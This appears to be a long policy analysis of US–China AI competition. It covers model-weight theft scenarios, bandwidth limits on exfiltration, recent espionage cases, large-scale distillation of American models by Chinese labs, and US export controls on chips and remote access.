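The scenario nevertheless includes only one theft of weights, in early 2027, partly because the theft makes a second one harder. Dean expects the U.S. government to find out within a month and help OpenBrain improve its security. OpenBrain then moves to level 4, and the full move from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months. He expects China to reach level 5 a few months sooner, since it has concentrated its work in one development zone and started government-backed security earlier.

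OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, is a file of about 10 terabytes. The fast connections out of the data centers are closed, so copying it the way the spies copied Agent-2 would take more than three months. China could still mount a larger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would see the preparations.

China also has less to gain from a second theft. After the first, it is only two or three months behind, and a new operation might take that long to prepare. The scenario moves so quickly that there is time for only a few such operations. Even so, one of its authors later called the choice between one theft and several a toss-up.

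A researcher who commented on the scenario before its release has since become more doubtful that China would steal only once, though he still considers it possible. He now guesses that China would steal again, taking at least the results of the later stages of training and probably the full weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4. Developers have been moving toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, and thieves may be able to compress a model more than he had thought. Both make slow connections less useful as a defense. A thief might also recover some of the later training through distillation, without stealing the weights.

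The later dates give both sides more time to prepare, but they also make a second theft more attractive, because the U.S. lead can grow again after the first.

Dean is more pessimistic about secrets. He expects about 2,000 employees at the leading American company to have access to important findings through 2026. He assumes that 0.5% of them leak to China at first, as spies or under pressure. This is roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important workers on the Manhattan Project. He expects the share of employees who leak to peak at 1%, or about 20 people, in 2026.

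The company then cuts access to 200 people and later to about 100. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of the 200 is compromised is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 100 people it is still 63%. At 0.5% each, the figures are 63% and 39%. Good vetting would lower each person's risk, but cutting the number of people is not enough on its own. Dean has the last spy lose access when the group shrinks to 100, and even then he doesn't expect level 5 for secrets until 2028.

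### Limiting how fast data can leave

A data center can make a model slower to steal by limiting how fast data can leave. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes. At a limit of one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second, copying it out would take 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. The limit doesn't prevent theft by itself, but it gives the defenders that long to notice.

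In *AI 2027*, a thief copies the 2.5 terabytes of Agent-2 in under two hours, which requires a transfer rate of at least about 350 megabytes per second. To make stealing the 10 terabytes of Agent-3 take at least three months, outbound transfers would have to be limited to about 1.3 megabytes per second, less than 1/250 of that rate.

Such a limit may be workable for a research laboratory but too tight for a company that serves the public from the same data center. One megabyte of text is roughly 250,000 tokens, the short pieces of words that models produce. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, the limit allows 5,000 users at a time, far too few for a popular product. It is therefore most practical for unreleased models that only the company's own researchers use, which are also the ones most worth stealing.

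Under a fixed upload limit, the time needed to steal a model shrinks in proportion to the model's size. A model with 200 billion parameters stored at half a byte each takes up 100 gigabytes, which a thief could copy out in about 28 hours under the same limit of one megabyte per second. To get back to 11.6 days, the company would have to lower the limit to a tenth of a megabyte per second, enough for 500 users. Developers have a commercial reason to make models smaller, since small models are cheaper to run, but doing so also makes them faster to steal.

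A company can also check what passes through the connection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a model's output for signs that someone is using it to smuggle out the weights. This is meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, which would take a laboratory from level 3 to level 4. None of this protects secrets, because a secret can fit in a kilobyte. An employee can memorize that much, or send it through a one-megabyte-per-second limit in a thousandth of a second.

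### Known cases

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer involved information about the computers that train models. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government counted 105 documents that contained trade secrets about Google's chips and how it combines them into supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in Shanghai. Prosecutors told the court that he had promised investors an AI supercomputer based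 on Google's technology.

In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Of the two charges, only economic espionage requires the thief to know or intend that the act will benefit a foreign government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had cited Chinese national policy to investors and had applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government.

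Judge Vince Chhabria didn't think this was enough, and in August he threw out the seven espionage convictions but left the other seven in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government", according to the judge, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

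On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's October report on the sanctions against his company. The State Department imposed those sanctions on 19 October and also sanctioned the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities. The law it used applies to anyone who benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the sanctions don't establish a link to the Chinese government either.

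The other prominent case involves OpenAI and has no known connection to China. On 30 September, the company found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

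Any state link in the Alfozan case would be to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage. On 24 November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says a hearing was due on 3 December.

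British intelligence has made a more direct accusation against China, but it concerns universities. In September, MI5 said a research institution linked to China had paid for academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and passed the findings to Chinese intelligence agencies, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). More than 100 researchers may have contributed without knowing it. The newspaper also describes the Nvidia affair, which concerns chips that reached China, not stolen models.

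China is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft by anyone as of December 2025, and the cases that became public in 2026 don't include one. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Ding and Alfozan became known because their employers found out, and a state that had copied a model would have every reason to keep it secret. The theft might not show up in public comparisons of Chinese and American models either, since the government could use the stolen model in secret.

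### How protection slows research

The most obvious drawback of tighter security comes from dividing researchers into compartments, so that each person sees only what their project requires. A spy then learns less, but researchers also learn less from one another. Two teams may spend weeks on the same problem without knowing it, and someone who could have spotted an error may never see the code. Compartments probably hinder work on methods the most, because researchers improve methods by combining one another's results.

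Isolating a network from the internet also slows work, because engineers have to inspect outside software before they bring it in and can't easily use online tools or rented computers elsewhere. A fully isolated model can't serve customers, so the company either earns nothing from it or keeps a second, less protected copy.

Vetting also takes time, and strict vetting could exclude many of the people who do the work. American security clearances normally require citizenship, and many researchers at American laboratories came from abroad. Those who lose access may go home and take what they know with them. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California. He returned to China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile program. Nationality is also an imperfect guide to who will leak. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union,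 was born in Germany, but two other Los Alamos spies, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York.

Automated research could make some of these measures easier to adopt. Dean thinks a company can cut access from 2,000 people to 200 largely because AI will be doing much of the research by then. A company that made the same cut today would lose the work of most of its researchers, but one that waits for automation leaves its secrets exposed in the meantime.

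Estimates of how much security measures would slow research overall are rough. The slight slowdown in *AI 2027* is the authors' judgment, and it applies to a company whose AI already does much of the work. The SL5 Task Force tries to design its standard so that laboratories can maintain their pace, which suggests that its members regard lost speed as a serious obstacle.

A simple calculation shows how much of a research slowdown might be worth accepting for better security. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, a theft would cut that to two months, and better security would reduce the chance of a theft in the coming year from 50% to 10%. The expected loss from theft then falls from 2 months to 0.4, a saving of 1.6 months. If the security measures slow research by 10% for the year, the leader would lose 1.2 months, so they would be narrowly worthwhile. The break-even point is a slowdown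 of about 13%.

These probabilities are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. But security measures delay the leader whether or not anyone tries to steal the model, so the defenses matter more than the theft for predicting when powerful AI will first arrive.

A company that bears this cost alone also falls behind its American rivals, and it may worry more about them than about China. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their property. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), each added layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society as a whole. The agenda also holds that level 5 requires powers only a government has, such as counterintelligence against foreign states, and suggests shared funding, guaranteed government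 purchases or common facilities. Public money could pay for buildings and guards but would not make up for lost research time. A rule that applied to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alike would at least keep each from losing ground to the other two.

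## How much of the American lead passes to China through distillation?

A laboratory that guards its weights perfectly can still lose part of its lead through distillation, in which rivals train their models on the answers its model sells to customers. Chinese companies have almost certainly distilled American models on a large scale, and doing so probably cuts the compute they need several-fold. That might advance them by about half a year, and probably less, since they could get some of the benefit in other ways.

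### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, the developer of a weaker model (the student) sends many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar text. To make the student better at repairing software, the developer might send the teacher 100,000 faulty programs and train the student on the repairs, ideally with the reasoning behind them. The student learns patterns that also apply to programs that were not in its training data.

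Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to possible outputs. American companies don't reveal enough of those probabilities to customers, so outsiders have to work from the text the model produces.

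A teacher can help in other ways too. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from training data and to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most on hard tasks. For example, only a very capable model can judge whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language.

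Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, including skills they never thought to ask about. A distiller gets only a sample of the model's behavior, needs a good model of its own to train, and can't reach models that the company keeps in-house. But a distiller doesn't have to break into anything. None of RAND's security levels would help much, because a company has to send answers to its customers.

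Distillation also differs legally from what Linwei Ding did. Ding was convicted over confidential files he copied, whereas model output isn't even copyrighted. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts pointed this out in July. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the provider's terms of service, and opening accounts under false names may break other laws. Lambert notes that academics and small American developers worried about those terms for years, but no provider acted against them. Congress may make the rules stricter for foreign companies. According to CNAS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill in April that would direct the government to identify and punish those who extract American models' capabilities in this way.

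### The September advisory

The U.S. government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers and other intermediaries to hide that the requests came from them.

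The U.S. agencies think the Chinese government likely knew about the distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed it.

Their strongest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale can't settle how much distillation matters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens from American models would have added less than 1%. That small share could still be important, because those tokens would be far more useful than ordinary web text, especially late in training.

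The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it excludes the cost of distilled data. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that this figure had persuaded investors that a frontier model could be cheap. DeepSeek said that the figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research. But the agencies don't estimate what the distilled data cost, so readers can't tell how much it would add to the total.

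The dates in the agencies' account are a bigger problem. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of the twelve didn't exist when R1 and V3 first appeared.

| DeepSeek version | Released | Models on the agencies' list that were available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" |
| R1 | January 2025 | No others |
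| V3 update | March 2025 | Also Claude 3.7 |
| R1 update | May 2025 | Also two Gemini 2.5 previews, Claude Sonnet 4, "GPT-4 Nano" |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Also Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Also Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

"GPT-4 Nano" presumably means GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. The R1 update of May 2025 could have drawn on several of the twelve models, though Claude Sonnet 4 had come out only six days earlier. Only V3.2 could have used all twelve, and it appeared well after the period the agencies give. Most likely, the agencies used "V3" for the whole series and got the end date wrong.

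On that reading, the list is evidence about DeepSeek's later updates but provides very little evidence about the original R1, the release that drew wide attention. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models for R1, but OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o1, isn't on the list.

The entry on Moonshot also needs care because it includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI released under a license that lets anyone build on it. The agencies say that Moonshot also used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Shen reports that when a White House adviser made a similar accusation in July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so his company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS".

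This is a good argument against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable 5. But Fable 5 could still have contributed to the last stage of training, because a developer can collect a few billion tokens and fine-tune a nearly finished model on them in two weeks.

### What the American companies report

The most detailed published account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax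 moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP. The activity lasted only about six weeks.

Lambert assumes that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column applies his assumption to each company.

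| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 288–720 billion |

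DeepSeek is the most famous company in the table but by far the smallest user, with under 1% of the exchanges in the February report. Lambert thinks so little data would have a negligible effect on its next model. CNAS divides the February total among the three companies and notes that each share would be much larger than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. That comparison makes sense for MiniMax, but DeepSeek's actual share was less than 6.4 billion tokens.

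The totals are Anthropic's own counts and could understate or overstate the amount of distillation. They leave out anything the company missed and anything that went through other American models, but some of the traffic they include may not have produced training data. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI.

OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. CNAS says Google found one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not explicitly say who was responsible. OpenAI named Chinese entities and described the suppliers and methods behind their campaigns as a "maturing ecosystem".

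### The Chinese replies

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the advisory the next day, telling the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributing China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to ABC News' request for comment. A Fudan University commentary (2026) on an earlier White House memo argues that Washington wants to keep both access to frontier AI and the competition around it aligned with American interests.

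In July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Moonshot says this architecture made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. Huang added that a new training method gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as the company would otherwise get from 40 trillion. These are the company's own numbers, but Dean Ball, a critic who works on strategy at OpenAI, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

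Some Western researchers also think the effect is exaggerated. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) draws on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' output, to argue that distilled data mainly gives a model a starting point. The large gains come later, when the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes, and another model's answers are little use for that. Chinese companies distill because it is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples. If they lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts, as American companies pay experts at home.

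DeepSeek's R1 research supports this. The company trained one version entirely by reinforcement learning, without any worked examples of reasoning. That version learned to reason, though it was less efficient and behaved a bit oddly.

Beren's account probably understates the teacher's role in reinforcement learning, though. Even if the student model has to make its own attempts at the problems, Chinese companies can use American models to write the problems and grade the attempts. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude as a grader.

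On the other side, Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI. These papers show that Chinese researchers study the technique closely, including ways to avoid detection, but close study doesn't show how much distillation contributes. CNAS argues that competitive companies wouldn't invest so much in distillation if it didn't pay. That's reasonable, but distillation is so much cheaper than hiring experts that it would pay even if the gain were modest.

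Dependence on distillation may also vary between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* suggests that independent laboratories need it most, because large technology groups can use data from their other businesses. It cites as evidence that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the four large groups distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, the biggest of the four, so that evidence no longer holds.

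### How much capability passes

Nobody has measured the effect of distillation on a Chinese frontier model. That would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if the companies handed over everything needed.

Smaller experiments show that the gains can be large but uneven. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that training a small open model from Meta on the worked solutions of American commercial models raised its score on school mathematics problems from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Its score was 3% when it was trained on questions and final answers alone. On harder competition problems, the model scored only 12% to 16% after training on worked solutions, compared with 11% after training on answers alone.

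A weak model can sometimes learn from a strong one without any training. *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) compared how a strong and a weak model handled the same tasks, wrote the lessons into a document and gave it to the weak model to consult. This closed 75% to 95% of the gap between them on spreadsheets, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. These are narrow skills, and a document like this is unlikely to close as much of the gap across everything a frontier model can do.

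Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the best overall estimate, a weak guess that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, but less than tenfold. The paper compares models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's output. The saving in compute was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so a single benchmark can be very misleading. The size of the distilled model also matters. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

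If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a threefold saving equals roughly 5.7 months (12 × log₁₀ 3) and a fivefold saving 8.4 months. If the saving was threefold, Chinese public models might have been about ten to fourteen months behind without any distillation, instead of the measured four to eight.

This estimate probably overstates the effect. It assumes that distillation saves compute on everything a laboratory does, but MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on experiments than on final training runs. It also assumes that the companies would not replace distillation with anything else. Lambert doubts that the benefit would show up clearly in the lag.

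SCSP estimates from Epoch's chart that the Chinese lag grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 in November, while the alleged distillation campaigns were under way. Distillation didn't guarantee that China would catch up, but the gap might have grown even more without it, so the trend doesn't establish how much of the American lead passes to China this way.

### Can the student overtake the teacher?

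U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese distill American models and "can never get ahead of us". This is roughly true of pure imitation. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), very small models learned from larger ones to write summaries, and each student was limited by the quality of its teacher. A teacher that reasoned before answering raised its student's score by 18.7 points, while one that didn't reason added almost nothing.

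But a company can combine several teachers and then improve the student through its own reinforcement learning. For example, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time better than its larger Opus model, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation within the company.

The same seems to happen on individual tests in China. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* argues that Z.ai's GLM 5.1 can beat its alleged teachers in some areas, though the best American models remained ahead overall. scaling01 reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks.

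Distillation is less likely to take a laboratory past the frontier as a whole. The advisory accuses Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, yet CAISI found that Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, was only about as capable as the older GPT-5.2. Epoch AI thinks that a laboratory with less compute can overtake only by inventing better methods of its own. Distillation could still help indirectly, by keeping that laboratory close enough to the frontier for one good invention to put it ahead.

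### Hiding the reasoning and refusing customers

American companies already hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning. Google used to show Gemini's but stopped, probably for fear of distillation, according to Lambert. Hiding the reasoning should make distillation somewhat less effective. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, and generally even less from answers alone. But they still learned a fair amount from the summaries, which companies can't easily drop without making their products worse.

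Hiding a model's reasoning text can also fail. In October, the security company Xint reported a flaw that let its researchers move reasoning text between OpenAI models, which could make distillation cheaper (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

The three agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, they want companies to make those changes without telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would go elsewhere. An honest customer with heavy usage might then get worse answers and never find out why. Toner (2026) told the Senate that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

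Sharing information is difficult too. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon sees the requests but Anthropic may not, and Amazon promises its customers not to pass them on. CNAS also notes that if one Chinese company distills an American model and publishes the weights, the others can freely distill from the published model.

Lambert concludes that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models. Companies could withhold that access. Outsiders can't distill a model that Anthropic uses only internally, and if Anthropic delays a release by three months, distillers start three months later. But Anthropic would lose three months of sales, and its American competitors might not wait.

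### A faster follower or a slower leader?

Distillation could also slow the leader by taking away its income. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that American companies have to recover billions in training costs, while companies that distill can charge much less or give their models away. Ball conceded that K3 wasn't simply distilled, but objected that open-weight models reduce the return on frontier research and called them a decelerationist force.

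The argument is sound in principle, since lower profits would eventually mean fewer chips and smaller training runs. But it applies to any cheap competitor, whether or not it distills, and by December OpenAI was already undercutting Z.ai on price per task. Detecting distillers and checking customers' identities also burden American companies, though much less than compartmentalizing their research would.

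The evidence that distillation speeds up a follower is much better. It includes American companies' records of large distillation campaigns, experiments in which student models improved a great deal, and Epoch's rough estimate of a several-fold saving.

A follower can't use distillation to make a capability first appear earlier, because distillation needs a teacher model that already has it. But distillation can help the follower reach the same level sooner, and the gain may grow if the distilled model then helps with research, as Wildeford expects. An American company that found a dangerous flaw in its newest model might therefore have several months less to fix it before a Chinese company caught up.

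## What do export controls do to China's AI progress?

A Chinese laboratory that distills American models still needs chips to train its own model, run experiments and serve customers. U.S. export controls make those chips scarce and expensive in China. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but so many chips have reached China despite them that outsiders can only roughly estimate the shortage. The controls have also helped Huawei by keeping Nvidia, its strongest competitor, out of the Chinese market, though Beijing now seems willing to keep Nvidia out even when Washington lets it sell there.

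### How a license rule works

Export controls usually require a company to get a license before sending listed goods to certain places or customers, rather than banning the sale outright. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles the applications. It reviews some goods under a presumption of denial, which means nearly every application fails, and others case by case. Moving a chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review can matter as much as a new law.

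These rules cover exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, transfers within a foreign country, and many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but Nvidia still needs a license to sell the best ones to a Chinese company. Some rules apply only if the seller knows how the buyer will use the goods. Under these rules, knowing includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't protect itself just by not asking.

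Besides AI chips, the United States restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, and many of the machines that make chips. The restrictions on machines limit what China can produce for itself. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its best machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet immersion machines and have to repeat some steps several times to get comparably fine circuits, which costs more and spoils more chips.

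### From October 2022 to the H200

The first broad controls came on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a license only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its chips, kept their processing power the same and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

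In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from its test for restricted chips and extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the processing power of its H100 but more memory. The H20 is poor for training models but quite good for running trained ones.

The December 2024 rules extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). By then, it was known that TSMC had unknowingly made processors for Huawei, which ordered them through another company. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging firms new procedures for checking who their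 customers really are.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and three months later it promised to grant those licenses. In December 2025, the president said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, if the U.S. government got a quarter of the proceeds. BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

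### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in Malaysia. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

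The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed course on 16 November, and the new rule took effect three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that finishing the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

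The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo (the "D:5" list, which includes China). A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. If a data center takes on such customers after it has the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. BIS will decide each case individually, so the rule is not a complete ban.

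The rule still regulates the chips and what a data center does with them, so AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) is wrong to describe it as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without overturning it.

"A lot of computing power" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

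That is small by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would need more than two years to match the compute that went into GPT-4. They would need a little over five months to match Kimi K2 Thinking, which took about a fifth as much compute. A company might accept that wait for one training run, but it would also need chips for the many experiments that come first.

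An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centers together if they are linked to share work and copy data as a single system. Under that wording, a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. These would be of little use for one large training run but could work well for serving customers, since each site can answer requests on its own. According to AIAIAI.FYI, analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis think Chinese laboratories may start training at home and running their models abroad.

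Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. If they continue without one, they risk losing access to future chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. This probably helps ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, although inspectors may find it difficult to tell whether a cluster is recommending videos or training a language model.

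The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from these countries. Companies with American headquarters don't need these licenses if the exporter files reports. The rule leaves chip designers in countries that face a license requirement with fewer ways to show a factory that their designs are not controlled AI chips.

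The rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. The repeal removes the export classification for AI model weights, so American companies face fewer restrictions on publishing or selling weights abroad than on shipping the chips to run them.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But it leaves at least one large gap inside the United States. Chinese companies can still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis, 2026). Selling a chip to a Chinese firm on American soil isn't an export either.

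Even so, business in Southeast Asia changed quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers they couldn't ship servers already on order. Some data center owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans.

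### The bills in Congress

Congress is close to writing some of these restrictions into law, which would make it harder for a president to trade them away. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The ban itself wouldn't cover the H200, because it is a generation older than Blackwell.

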